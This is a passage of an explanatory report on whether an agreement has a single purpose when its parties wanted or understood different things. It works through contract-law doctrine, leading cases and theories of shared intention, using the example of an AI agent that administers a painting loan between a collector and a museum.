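# Whether an agreement has a single purpose when the parties wanted different things

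## What the spirit of an agreement is, and how it can fail to be single

The letter of an agreement is its wording and what that wording means by itself. The spirit is the purpose people take the agreement to serve, which they use to decide what the words leave unclear. Lawyers draw this contrast for statutes and contracts, diplomats for treaties, and business people for deals.

The parties to an agreement may have wanted different things from it, understood its terms differently, or never settled the point they later dispute. People who appeal to the spirit of the agreement assume that there is one, but contract lawyers, treaty lawyers, theorists of legislation and philosophers of shared intention disagree about whether an agreement still has a single purpose in such cases.

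The disagreement now matters for software as well. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes writing instructions for AI agents in terms of legal standards, such as a fiduciary's duty to act for the client, because nobody can list in advance what an agent should do in every situation. The aim is that agents would come to share "the spirit of a directive". In the paper's running example, a client tells an automated financial adviser to optimise her wealth for retirement, and it takes enormous risks because the instruction left out what she cared about, a comfortable old age. The adviser has one client whose intent it can get right or wrong, but an agent that works for both sides of a contract has no single person whose intent it can follow.

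### What people mean by the spirit of a deal

In business writing, "the spirit of an agreement" has a fairly definite meaning. *Negotiating the spirit of the deal* (Fortgang, Lax and Sebenius, 2003), a Harvard Business Review article, observes that experienced negotiators work hard on price, equity splits and exit clauses but neglect what it calls the social contract. Two firms can sign identical terms while one believes it is entering a long partnership and the other a series of separate transactions. In an extract from their later book, also titled *Negotiating the Spirit of the Deal*, Lax and Sebenius define the social contract as the parties' expectations about their agreement. Some of these expectations concern the deal's real nature and how long it should last. The rest concern how the parties will work together to make decisions, handle unforeseen events and resolve disputes.

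Their example is a joint venture between a national hospital chain and a regional health care provider. Each had a hospital in the same area, and the two hospitals duplicated facilities and competed for the same doctors and patients. The partners agreed to manage both through a venture whose managers earned bonuses for maximising its profits. The regional provider saw the venture as a way to extend its network and tried to make the whole network efficient, which the bonuses did not reward. The national chain had no other hospital in the region and worried about what would remain if the venture failed, so it refused to merge duplicate departments, although merging them was fully consistent with the contract. The venture dissolved. Lax and Sebenius are professional negotiation advisers and do not name the hospitals, so the story illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

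On this definition, the spirit consists of each party's expectations, which may not match. Fortgang and colleagues therefore tell negotiators to discuss the social contract before they sign. They treat a common spirit as something the parties have to create, because signing the same document does not produce one.

### A painting on loan

The rest of this report uses a simpler example. A collector lends a painting to a museum for five years, on the condition that it "shall be kept on public display". The collector wants the painting to become famous, while the museum wants to teach local visitors. An AI agent administers the loan for both of them. In the second year, the collector asks to send the painting on a six-month tour of other cities, and the museum objects. The agent has to say whether the spirit of the agreement allows the tour.

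An interpretation might begin with the letter of the agreement. A painting that hangs in a gallery three hundred miles away is on public display in the ordinary sense of the words. A painting in a crate on a lorry is not, but neither is one in a conservator's studio, and few people would call an afternoon's cleaning a breach. "Kept" may mean that the painting must stay where it is, or only that the museum must not leave it in a store room. Even much plainer wording leaves room for disagreement. Nay recounts an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the experimenters ran the programs on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued.

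Lawyers have two well-developed ways to proceed from here, which they have debated mostly in relation to statutes. Textualist interpretation reads words by their ordinary meaning in context, without appeal to a further purpose, while purposive interpretation reads them by the purpose they were meant to serve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of the US Congress, textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey with the disputed words, while purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve. Both camps look at context, but Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, argues that textualists give priority to evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, and purposivists to evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems.

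The line between them is less sharp than the labels suggest. *Are We All Textualists Now?* (2026) points out that Justice Antonin Scalia, himself a textualist, counted a text's evident purpose as part of the context that gives its words meaning. A textualist could therefore grant that a display clause evidently exists so that the public can see the picture. But the public can see it either on tour or at home, and a purpose that both parties could accept is too general to decide between them. Anyone who wants to settle the dispute by purpose needs a more specific one, and there are then two candidates, such as fame and local teaching.

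### Three ways for the parties to differ

How the agent should interpret this depends on facts the contract does not record, because the same clause and request can arise from three different histories.

In one case, the parties had different aims but understood the terms the same way. Suppose that, if asked on signing day whether the painting could hang in another city, the collector and the museum would both have said yes, provided the public could see it there. Then the agreement allows the tour. The museum may regret the term, but it understood it as the collector did. If both would have said no, the agreement would just as clearly rule the tour out. Either way, the agent needs only the reading they shared, not their reasons for wanting the loan.

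Different aims are harmless on their own, and most exchanges depend on them. A baker sells bread because he would rather have the money, and the customer buys it because she would rather have the bread. Lax and Sebenius even treat differences between the parties as a source of value. Egypt and Israel took incompatible positions on the boundary in the Sinai, but Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it cared about most. Parties can also reach a deal because they expect different outcomes. An owner who expects her company to flourish and a buyer who doubts it can agree on a fixed payment now and a further payment that depends on results. The deal works, even though they sign for opposite reasons, because they both understand the payment clause in the same way.

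Different aims do no harm as long as the terms give each side enough of what it wanted and both are content to be held to them. The Sinai terms served both sides' aims. In the hospital venture, the partners' different purposes wrecked the deal because the contract rewarded the venture's standalone profits, which were neither partner's goal, so each had a reason to work against the written terms from the start.

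A second history is one of divergent understandings, in which the parties attached different meanings to the same words. The collector took "on public display" to mean on display anywhere, while the museum took it to mean on display in this museum, since that was where the painting was going. Each will now sincerely tell the agent that the contract already answers the question. Even if both had the same aim, such as making the painting famous, they could still have read the clause in these two ways, so an agent that looked into their motives would be investigating the wrong thing.

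In the remaining history, the parties left a point unsettled. Nobody thought of touring, so nobody had a reading of the clause that covered it. The Congressional Research Service lists this kind of oversight among the reasons a statute may be silent, and adds that vague language can also come from compromise, when settling the matter might have prevented a deal. So a point can stay unsettled by oversight or on purpose. Economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts, and Frydlinger and Hart ask what happens when the parties to one have different views about the right response to a shock.

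The parties' different aims do no harm while the agreement's words cover the case, but they become the whole difficulty when the words don't. If both parties had wanted fame, an agent could fill the gap from their purpose without much trouble, because a tour makes a painting better known. But one wanted fame and the other wanted to teach local visitors, who would lose the picture for half a year. The agent can't settle the quarrel by consulting the purpose, because the parties' aims conflict on the same question.

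Confusing these histories leads to bad answers. If the agent treats divergent aims as a defect in the contract, it will reopen a question the parties had settled. If it treats divergent understandings as an oversight, it will add a new term even though each party believes, with some reason, that it already has one.

### Whether a purpose exists and whether anyone could know it

The agent may have trouble telling which history it is dealing with. Suppose it has only the signed contract and some polite letters about insurance. Those papers fit a purpose of fame, a purpose of local teaching, and several others. This is a case of underdetermination, in which all the evidence about an agreement fits two or more purposes equally well.

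The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces underdetermination with an example. If someone knows only that you spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, they can tell that you did not buy six oranges, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The entry also distinguishes transient underdetermination, which further evidence could remove, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence would remove.

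The onlooker can still rule out six oranges. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) calls a case determinate if exactly one outcome is legally acceptable, indeterminate if every imaginable outcome is, and underdeterminate if the law rules out some outcomes but leaves more than one. The loan works in the same way. Let *P* be the set of purposes that fit all the evidence. The spirit settles a question whenever every purpose in *P* gives the same answer, even if nobody can say which purpose is the right one. The museum may not lock the painting in a vault for a year, because that would serve neither fame nor teaching. The collector may not borrow it back to hang in a private dining room. The tour is hard because the purposes in *P* give different answers about it.

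In the shopping example, there is a fact about what you bought, and a receipt would reveal it. When the evidence underdetermines the purpose of an agreement, there may be a single purpose that nobody can find, or there may never have been one. Suppose there were a complete record of everything the collector and the museum's director thought and said until they signed. If it showed that they had agreed over lunch to make the painting famous, then they had a common purpose and the agent just doesn't know it. If they had different understandings, the record would show two answers to the question of the tour. If they never considered touring, it would show none. In the last two cases, even the complete record would not give the agent a single purpose.

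W. V. O. Quine raised a much more radical doubt of this second kind about language. He imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Everything the speaker does fits the translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well, and Quine concluded that no fact makes either one correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls his scepticism "not epistemological but constitutive", because on his view there is no determinate meaning to know. The case of the painting doesn't depend on so radical a doubt, since the two people who signed the contract can have had different purposes even if every word in it has a clear meaning.

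Legal writing often mixes up the two questions. The Congressional Research Service states that a legislature's actual intent about the precise case before a court is usually unknowable. In support, it cites Judge Learned Hand, who held that the people who wrote the words often "did not have any intent at all" about the case, which is a claim about existence. Hand's further claim, that nobody can strictly know what they would have said if they had thought of it, is about knowledge of a hypothetical intent. Vogenauer (2012), in *Interpretation of Contracts*, a survey of European private law, describes model rules that put the parties' common intention first and the understanding of reasonable persons second. He thinks there are few cases in which anyone could prove a common intention that differed from the reasonable reading. This doubt is about proof, so it would stand even if parties often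 had common intentions.

Courts don't need to distinguish a hidden common intention from an absent one, because a judge who cannot find one must still decide the case and uses the same substitute either way. The agent that administers the loan has more choices. Searching old emails and minutes is worthwhile if a common purpose exists and the evidence is merely thin. If none exists, the search is a waste of time, and an agent that still reports a single purpose has produced an invented intent, a purpose ascribed to the parties without evidence that they held it. The agent can also tell the two sides that they differ and ask them what they want. Whatever they answer will then be a new agreement, since they never had one on this point.

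### Five views

Theorists have answered the question of what the spirit is, if it is anything, in five main ways:

1. The spirit is what the parties really shared, so where the collector and the museum had no common intention about touring, the loan has no spirit on that point.
2. The spirit is what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood by the agreement, whatever either of them privately had in mind.
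3. The parties agreed only on the words, and any purpose beyond the words belongs to one side or to nobody.
4. The interpreter has to construct the purpose, for instance by working out the term that the two would have agreed on had they considered a tour.
5. The parties left the question open, and a faithful reader reports it as open instead of closing it for them.

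## The view that the spirit is what the parties really shared

The collector has to lend the painting, and the museum has to hang it, only because they agreed to. This is the main reason for thinking that the spirit of the loan must be a common intention, one the two in fact shared when they agreed. If the agent reads the display clause in the light of a purpose that only one of them had, or that neither had, it holds somebody to an arrangement they never accepted. Baron Martin, one of the judges, made this objection during argument in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case in the English Court of Exchequer about a cargo of cotton. When the seller's lawyer tried to hold the buyers to a ship they had not meant, Martin replied that this was "imposing on the defendant a contract different from that which he entered into".

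The view also explains why the spirit should sometimes prevail over the letter. If both parties meant something other than what the words ordinarily mean, holding them to the words serves neither of them. An outsider's idea of what such deals are usually for is a much weaker reason to override the words, since the parties at least signed the words.

### Rules that put shared meaning first

Contract law gives this view a good deal of support. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, although it isn't legislation. Its § 201(1), which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces, provides that if the parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs. The official comments on the next section give an example. A builder does concrete work on a bridge at a price per square yard of "concrete surface included in the bridge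 deck". A deck has a top, sides and an underside, but the estimates before and after the award of the contract counted only the top. If both parties understood the phrase that way, the builder is paid only for the top.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law, adopts the same priority in its principles for international commercial contracts. Article 4.1(1) requires interpreters to follow the parties' common intention. According to the official comment, a meaning the parties shared prevails over both the literal meaning and the one a reasonable person would have given the words. The reasonable person's understanding applies only when interpreters cannot establish a common intention. Suppose a publisher's contract specifies a book of "about 300 pages", but during the negotiations the publisher assured the author that the number was an administrative formality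 and that she could exceed it substantially. If she delivers 500 pages, the interpreter must take the assurance into account.

Both examples concern what the parties took their words to mean. Section 202(1) of the Restatement deals instead with purpose, and gives great weight to the parties' principal purpose if it can be ascertained. According to the comment, the parties to a contract often have divergent or even conflicting interests, but they commonly join in seeking a "specific factual or legal result" which each regards as necessary to their own further ends.

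A result that both parties wanted can override explicit wording. In one of the Restatement's examples, a divorced father agrees to pay a trustee $1,200 a year for his son until the boy enters college, and $2,200 a year while he is a student, for up to four years. At nineteen the son finishes school and joins the army. Read literally, the agreement still requires the father to pay $1,200 a year, because the son hasn't entered college. But if a court finds that the main purpose was to maintain and educate the son, the father owes nothing during his military service. The parents may have felt quite differently about the arrangement, but both wanted their son provided for, and the army is now providing for him.

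### Two accounts of shared intention

If we say that two people had a common intention, we ascribe one intention to the pair, and it isn't obvious what that could be. *Shared intention and personal intentions* points out that the sentence "Larry and Meg intend to paint the living room" seems to ascribe the intention to Larry and Meg together, not to each separately. Philosophers have two well-known accounts of what makes such sentences true.

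The first view is that a shared intention consists of individuals' intentions that fit together in the right way. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they both travel there, partly through the other's own intention, which excludes throwing the other into the boot of a car. Each also intends to follow detailed plans that mesh with the other's, and to respond to what the other does along the way. Other things equal, each will keep the intention if and only if the other does. All this is largely out in the open between them.

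These conditions do not concern why they are going, and Bratman says explicitly that they may have different reasons. One could be visiting a sister while the other wants to see a baseball game. Their plan can also be partial, since people usually decide on a trip before they decide how to get from the airport.

In the same way, the collector and the museum can share a plan without sharing a purpose. Both intend the museum to show the painting for five years, the collector for fame and the museum for teaching, but their plan leaves open whether it will tour. Bratman thinks of a shared intention as a framework within which people bargain about what they have left open. The framework rules out some outcomes from the start, such as selling the painting in the second year. It also puts pressure on each side to keep its plans compatible with the other's, so the collector can't just hire the lorry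 while the museum is booking school visits. But it doesn't settle where the painting should hang.

Bratman's account also doesn't explain why the agreement binds. He argues that people can share an intention without owing each other anything, as when the members of a string quartet all insist that they have no obligations and still play together. He means his conditions to be sufficient for acting together, and promises are only one of several things that can keep the parties' intentions coordinated.

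The second account starts from the obligations that an agreement creates. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) imagines that Mike offers to walk the dog Fido at three if Jane will feed him at five, and Jane says that's fine. Gilbert rejects the view, which she thinks many philosophers would hold, that this is an exchange of promises. If each had simply made a promise, she argues, Jane would still have to feed Fido after Mike had failed to walk him. In an ordinary agreement, their obligations begin together and depend on each other. She concludes that an agreement is a joint decision, which rests on a joint commitment. She compares the commitment to a string that two people hold taut between them, which neither could do alone. Neither party can cancel the commitment without the other.

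Mike and Jane jointly accept that he is to walk the dog and she is to feed it, though Mike may want the exercise and Jane may want the barking to stop. Gilbert describes the parties to an agreement as separate individuals with "(possibly distinct) personal agendas", and a joint commitment needn't match any of those agendas. The collector and the museum could therefore be jointly committed to displaying the painting, while their aims of fame and teaching remained private. Gilbert is writing about everyday agreements, not legal contracts, but someone who holds the common-intention view can use her explanation of why a deal binds both sides.

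Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, stresses how similar the two theories are, and they give much the same result for the loan. The parties share an arrangement about who does what. Neither theory requires a further purpose behind the arrangement, though people usually look for such a purpose when they appeal to the spirit.

### Looking for common ground

The parties' aims may overlap even if they differ. The agent could list the acts that each party's purpose supports and treat the acts on both lists as the spirit of the loan. This is the common-ground reading.

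| Act | Supports fame? | Supports local teaching? | On both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display in the museum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six-month tour | Yes | No | No |
| A year in storage | No | No | No |
| Display online | Yes | Yes, since local schools can use the images | Yes |

On this view, if the museum wants to put good photographs of the painting on its website, the agent can say that doing so suits what both parties wanted, even if neither had thought of it.

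The parties' shared aims don't support the tour, because it appears only on the collector's list. That doesn't settle the dispute in the museum's favour, since a lack of shared support for the tour doesn't show that the parties agreed to forbid it. Display at the museum is on both lists, but this doesn't settle the dispute either. The collector prefers hanging the painting in the museum to leaving it in storage, but prefers a tour to both, so the parties still want different things for the six months in question.

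The museum wins only if we add a default rule that a party needs the other's consent for anything outside the common ground. If the default is instead that an owner may do whatever a loan doesn't rule out, the collector may go ahead with the tour, because it is outside the common ground but nothing in the loan rules it out. The result depends on the default, since the parties' aims are the same in both cases.

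The default therefore needs its own justification. Gilbert holds that neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone, which could justify the default. But this helps the museum only if the parties committed themselves to keeping the painting in the museum. If they committed themselves only to keeping it on display somewhere, a tour wouldn't cancel that commitment. So the agent can't apply Gilbert's rule without first knowing what the display clause covers, which is the point in dispute. Bratman's requirement that the parties' plans mesh is a little more useful, because it gives each side a reason to talk to the other before acting, though it doesn't give either side a veto.

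The legal texts that put common intention first don't contain a consent rule either. Under § 204 of the Restatement, when the parties have left out an essential term, the court supplies one that is reasonable in the circumstances, and article 4.8 of the UNIDROIT principles calls for an appropriate one. A court might think it reasonable to allow a short tour over the museum's objection.

A consent rule could still be a sensible choice. It protects whatever each party has come to rely on, and it treats them alike in one respect: the museum would also have to ask the collector before, for example, moving the painting into a classroom where only pupils could see it, since that would help teaching but not fame. But the rule favours whoever is content with things as they are, which in the dispute over the tour is the museum. It also needs careful wording, because moving the painting to another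 wall supports neither aim and so appears on neither list, yet nobody would expect the museum to ask permission. A better version would require consent only for acts that work against the other party's purpose.

The lists also depend on how the agent describes the acts. "A six-month tour" is not on the museum's list, but "a tour in July and August, while the schools are closed" may be. So an agent that found no common ground on the collector's request could look for a narrower version that both aims support. But it would then be proposing a compromise, and it shouldn't tell the parties that they had already agreed to one.

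### The two ships called Peerless

The common-ground reading applies to parties who understood their words alike but wanted different things. In Raffles v Wichelhaus, by contrast, the standard case of its kind, both parties wanted an ordinary sale but may have understood the words differently. The buyers agreed to buy 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one.

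The seller's lawyer argued that the words about the Peerless meant only that the deal was off if the vessel sank, so cotton from any ship of that name would do. Chief Baron Pollock compared the case to a sale of wine from a particular estate in France or Spain where two estates have the same name. The buyers' lawyer said that the existence of two ships revealed an ambiguity that wasn't apparent from the document itself, so the court could hear evidence about which ship each side had meant. If they had meant different ships, he argued, there was "no consensus ad idem" (no agreement on the same thing) and no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers.

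The judges gave no reasons. The famous Latin phrase is the lawyer's. The court never tried the question of what anyone had meant, because the seller had argued that the buyers' defence would fail even if it were true. Later lawyers have nevertheless drawn a general rule from the case. *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc*, a later American judgment reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, traces the rule from *Raffles* into the first Restatement and then into § 20 of the second.

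Open Casebook's *Formation* sets out Section 20, which is narrower than the slogan that a contract needs a meeting of minds. A misunderstanding prevents a contract only if the parties attached materially different meanings to what they said or wrote and neither is more to blame than the other. That is the case when neither party knew or had reason to know what the other meant, or when both did. If only one party knew or had reason to know of the difference, the other party's meaning prevails.

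This fits the common-intention view well. On that view, an agreement binds the parties because of what they shared, so it doesn't bind them if they had no shared intention on a point that mattered. Likewise, there would be no loan contract to interpret if the collector and the museum had attached materially different meanings to "on public display" and neither had reason to suspect it. The agent would then have to tell both parties that they had never validly made the loan it had administered for more than a year.

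### Too little common ground, or no contract

That outcome may be logical, but it would cause practical problems. In Raffles the buyers had refused the cotton, so the seller still had it and could look for another buyer. The museum has already insured the painting, planned lessons around it and perhaps turned down other loans. The collector has gone more than a year without it and has gained some of the publicity. If the contract never existed, somebody has to decide who owes whom, and the parties' common intention can't settle that, because by hypothesis they had none. A party who regrets the deal would also have a reason to claim afterwards that they had always understood the words differently.

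Legal scholars saw the difficulty early. In *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation Under the Restatement*, Palmer complained that a draft of the rule on misunderstanding would mean there was no contract in some situations where courts should, and almost certainly would, find one.

Even when the contract survives, the parties may share very little. The collector might have lent the painting to raise its price, while the museum wanted its scientists to check the attribution. These two aims may support no common act beyond hanging the painting on a wall, and an investigation that served the museum's aim might ruin the collector's. Fame and teaching both lead to public display, but that shared result is too general to settle the question of the tour.

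This weakness is likely to appear in the very cases that come to an agent or a court, because people usually quarrel where their interests conflict, and their aims tend not to overlap there. The father's payments to his son are an exception because the dispute concerned something both parents had wanted for the boy, which his military service happened to provide.

Vogenauer pointed out that even a real common intention may be hard to prove. UNIDROIT's comment adds that commercial parties seldom use words in a sense entirely different from the usual one, so its first rule matters less in practice than it might seem. Some courts won't consider the evidence if the words seem clear. In a 1974 Arkansas case, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Advanced Interpretation*, a construction contract gave a subcontractor $20,000 "for supervision". The firm's president had supervised the work himself, and he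 and his witnesses testified that the parties had agreed orally that his salary would be paid on top of that sum. The majority, with two judges dissenting, held that even if this was true, it couldn't alter the plain words, and reversed the trial court's award of the salary.

People who hold the common-intention view can reply that the problem of proof is partly a matter of what records survive, and that an agent that took part in the negotiations might have better records than a court usually sees. The agent could also look at what the parties did afterwards. According to the Restatement, the way the parties carry out an agreement is often the strongest evidence of what they meant. In one of its examples, a man kept paying royalties on an antiseptic's secret formula for twenty-five years after medical journals had published it, and only then claimed that his duty had ended when the secret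 came out. His conduct counts strongly against him. Likewise, if the painting had gone to a neighbouring town for several weekends in the first year and the museum had never objected, the agent would have some evidence that both parties had understood "display" to include display elsewhere, though a single weekend would be much weaker evidence.

A defender can say that § 20 seldom leads to the conclusion that no contract ever existed. It isn't triggered by different aims or an oversight. The misunderstanding must also be material, and the blame must not fall on one side alone. Under § 201(3), when the parties' meanings differ and neither prevails, neither party is bound by the other's meaning, although the result "may be" a failure of assent. That wording leaves room for a disagreement about one term to defeat only that term. The museum could keep the painting while the question of touring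 remained open.

The more basic reply, about thin common ground, is that if the parties shared very little, the spirit of their agreement contains very little, and an interpreter who finds more is inventing an intent. A court may still have to impose a fair term, and the parties may be glad of one, but they should know that it came from the court. This is a good reply to the charge that the view misdescribes agreements, but it doesn't make the view more useful for deciding the disputes people actually bring. If the collector and the museum never considered a tour, the agent can truthfully tell them that they had no common intention about it, but it will need another rule to decide whether the lorry may leave.

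## The view that the spirit is what a reasonable observer would find

People who make an agreement can rely only on what they see and hear of each other. When the museum planned its lessons around the painting, it relied on what the collector had said, written and done, because it had no access to what the collector privately meant. This is the main argument for objective interpretation, which means reading an agreement as a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood it. Such a reading doesn't depend on what either party was thinking, so an agreement can have a single purpose even if neither party had that purpose in mind.

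*The Interpretation of Written Contracts* (Edelman 2020) gives the example of a parent who promises his child that he will attend her swimming competition, then arrives for the final ten minutes, when all her races are over. This arguably satisfies the letter of his promise, but the child could reasonably take the promise to mean that he would be there in time to watch her swim. She can hold him to that even if he only ever intended to come for part of the event.

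Edelman, a judge of the High Court of Australia, also argues from the nature of duties. A contract can create new duties, and he thinks only communication should be able to do this. If your unspoken thoughts could decide what I owe you, I might owe you things I had no way of discovering. On this view, Baron Martin's complaint in the Peerless case applies instead to enforcing private meanings, because a court that held the museum to the collector's private meaning would impose on it a contract it had not entered into.

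### A reasonable person in the position of both parties

English and Australian judges still say that they are looking for "the intention of the parties". Edelman calls the phrase a shorthand, and concedes that English law might have done better to avoid it because it sounds subjective. He takes it to mean the intention that a reasonable person would infer from the words if a reasonable person in the position of both parties had written them. He quotes the English judge Lord Hoffmann, who held in a 2009 case that a court may correct the wording of a contract as heavily as it needs to, provided it is clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and "what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to have meant".

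Objective interpretation can therefore depart from the literal words. In a 1956 Australian case, a contract adopted a set of standard conditions "so far as they are inconsistent" with its own terms. The judges read "inconsistent" as "consistent", since nobody would carefully set out their terms and then import only the conditions that contradicted them. But the further a reading departs from the words, the more support it needs from the context, especially if professionals drafted the contract.

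The imagined observer knows only what was reasonably available to both parties. That includes the museum's programme of school visits if the museum had sent it to the collector before they signed, but not the collector's private hopes of fame.

This approach can override even an intention that both parties had. Edelman imagines a written agreement that runs for one year. During the negotiations, one party had mentioned ten years. The other never replied and nobody changed the document, but both came away believing that they had settled on ten. Under English and Australian law, he writes, the agreement lasts one year. A court could correct the document if they had openly agreed on ten years and then written it down wrongly, but it will not change the document to match thoughts that neither expressed.

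Not everyone accepts this. Jeremy Bentham called the English refusal to hear oral evidence of intention "an act of barefaced injustice". The French civil code puts the parties' common intention first and applies the standard of a reasonable person in the same situation only if interpreters can't discern that intention. Article 4.1(2) of the UNIDROIT principles also makes the reasonable person a fallback, but requires that person to be "of the same kind as the parties". According to the comment, this means someone with, for instance, the same command of the language, technical skill or business experience.

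UNIDROIT illustrates the rule with a cargo of oil sold at $80 a barrel. One party had in mind a barrel of 42 standard gallons and the other a barrel of 36 Imperial gallons. They had no common intention about the size, but "barrel" in the contract means 42 standard gallons because the international oil trade measures barrels in standard gallons. The party that was thinking of Imperial gallons is bound by that meaning too.

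Whether common intention or reasonable meaning comes first may matter less in court than in the written rule. Unilex's *Hansalaya Properties and Anr. v. Dalmia Cement (Bharat) Ltd* (2008) reports a dispute over two floors of an office building in New Delhi. The parties' letters gave a price per square foot and an approximate "carpet area", roughly the floor on which someone could lay a carpet. The sellers claimed that the parties had orally agreed to charge for the larger covered area. The Delhi High Court held the sellers to the letters and cited UNIDROIT's article in support, even though the article ranks common intention above the reasonable meaning of the words. The sellers had not proved the oral agreement, and the parties had calculated the instalments on the carpet area, so the judges saw no difference between what the letters said and what the parties had intended.

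### Whose meaning prevails

By contrast, under § 201(2) of the second Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, a court chooses between the two meanings the parties actually had. It compares what each party knew, or had reason to know, when they made the agreement, and does not look for a third meaning that a reasonable observer might have given the words.

Suppose again that the collector took "on public display" to mean on display anywhere, and the museum took it to mean only in its own building. The court can start with what each party actually knew. If the collector knew what the museum meant, and the museum did not know that the collector meant anything else, the museum's meaning prevails, even if a more careful museum would have noticed the difference. Someone who knows about a misunderstanding and keeps quiet can't complain that the other side was careless.

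If neither party knew what the other meant, the court asks what each had reason to know. The collector might have attended a presentation about weekly school visits to the painting over all five years, while the museum had heard nothing to suggest a tour. The museum's meaning would then prevail again, because the collector had reason to know it and the museum had no reason to know that the collector meant something different. If neither actual knowledge nor reason to know favours one side, § 201(3) applies and neither party has to accept the other's meaning.

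| What the parties knew or had reason to know at signing | Result |
|---|---|
| The collector knew the museum's meaning, and the museum knew of no other | The museum's meaning prevails, so no tour |
| The museum had a letter from the collector about showing the painting in other cities, and the collector had no reason to suspect a narrower reading | The collector's meaning prevails, so the tour may go ahead |
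| Neither had any reason to suspect a difference | Neither meaning binds the other party |
| Neither knew of the difference, but both had reason to suspect it | Neither meaning binds the other party |

What each party means by the clause and wants from the loan stays the same in every row. The rows differ only in whether the collector or the museum knew, or could have noticed, that they differed. Since the answer changes with those facts, § 201(2) can't be a way to discover the loan's purpose. It allocates the risk of a misunderstanding to the party better placed to prevent it. This is sensible, because a party who sees a misunderstanding coming can usually prevent it by asking one question.

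In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 case from North Carolina, nearly $94,000 depended on this comparison. A developer leased land for an office park at a fixed rent, on condition that he subdivide all of it into lots ready for individual leases by 30 September 1980. If he failed, he would owe a higher rent for the earlier years as well. By that date he had built on every lot but one, which was graded and had water and sewer lines. The trial court found that the owner had meant the condition to require at least that construction be ready to begin on every lot, while the developer had meant it to require at most that every lot be ready for a building.

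The appeal court accepted that the two had meant different things, but sent the case back because the trial judge had not determined what each knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning. If the developer had reason to know the owner's meaning and she had no reason to know his, her meaning would prevail. Otherwise her claim would fail, and the developer would keep the lower rent even though no one had decided that his reading was right.

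### What is chicken?

The best-known American case on objective interpretation, *Frigaliment* (1960), ended in a similar way. A Swiss company agreed to buy frozen chicken from a New York seller under two contracts. The first called for 75,000 pounds of birds weighing two and a half to three pounds each, at 33 cents a pound, and a smaller quantity of lighter birds at 36.5 cents. When the first shipment reached Switzerland, the buyer found that the heavier birds were stewing chickens, not young birds suitable for broiling and frying. The buyer sued. Judge Friendly's opinion begins, "The issue is, what is chicken?"

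Dictionaries supported both sides. The buyer argued that the lighter birds had to be young, since older ones don't come in that size, and that the heavier birds therefore had to be young too. Friendly was not persuaded, because a seller could fill an order for apples in two sizes with two different kinds of apple. The buyer also said that its cables, though mostly in German, had used the English word "chicken" because the German *Huhn* covers both broilers and stewing chickens. But the seller's negotiator testified that when he asked the buyer's contact in New York what kind of chickens it wanted, the man answered "any kind of chickens" and confirmed that the cable meant *Huhn*.

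The buyer then called witnesses to show that the poultry trade used "chicken" for young birds only. One said he would understand the word to mean a broiler, but in his own dealings he took care to write "broiler" when he wanted one. Another worked for a company that had supplied the disputed birds. He said that "chicken" did not include stewing chickens, yet when the seller ordered "chickens" from him, he asked which kind it wanted. Because the seller was new to the trade, the buyer had to show either that the seller actually knew of this usage or that it was so well established that everyone could be presumed to know it.

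A witness from a processing plant testified for the seller that chicken was "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey". The contract called for government-inspected Grade A birds, so the seller also relied on Department of Agriculture regulations that listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. Perhaps its best argument was about price. Young birds of the heavier size were selling for 35 to 37 cents a pound, and the buyer can hardly have expected the seller to supply them at 33 cents and lose money.

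Friendly found that the seller had believed stewing chickens would satisfy the contract, and that this belief matched one objective meaning of "chicken." He did not decide whether the buyer had meant young birds. The buyer was suing for breach, so it had to show that the contract used the word in the narrower sense, and it had not done so.

A reasonable observer would consider all this evidence about cables, prices and regulations, and it somewhat favoured the seller. But both meanings were still possible, so the case turned on the burden of proof. If the seller had been suing a buyer who refused the birds, it might have had to prove the broader sense, and the result could have been different. The agent would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof over the painting. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the painting can tour only if the museum has to show that the display clause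 forbids it, rather than the collector having to show that the clause permits it.

### Reading against the drafter, and with the weaker party

Another rule lawyers use to break a tie between readings is *contra proferentem*, which resolves doubts about a term against the party who supplied it. Article 4.6 of the UNIDROIT principles adopts it on the ground that whoever chose unclear wording should bear the risk. In UNIDROIT's example, a contractor drafts a clause making itself liable for damage caused by its employees' negligence, and the customer accepts the clause without discussion. An employee plays around with the customer's equipment after hours and breaks it. The contractor says the clause covers only employees acting in the course of their work, but without evidence to the contrary, the clause is read against the contractor.

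The trial judge in *Joyner* had used this rule to award the owner her money because the developer had drafted the condition. The appeal court disagreed. Nothing showed that he rather than she had chosen the words, and both were experienced, had similar bargaining power and had gone over the provision closely. The court also quoted the contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth, who wrote that the rule can scarcely be designed to find out what the parties meant. Its purpose is to protect people who had no say in the wording and to discourage drafters from leaving it vague on purpose.

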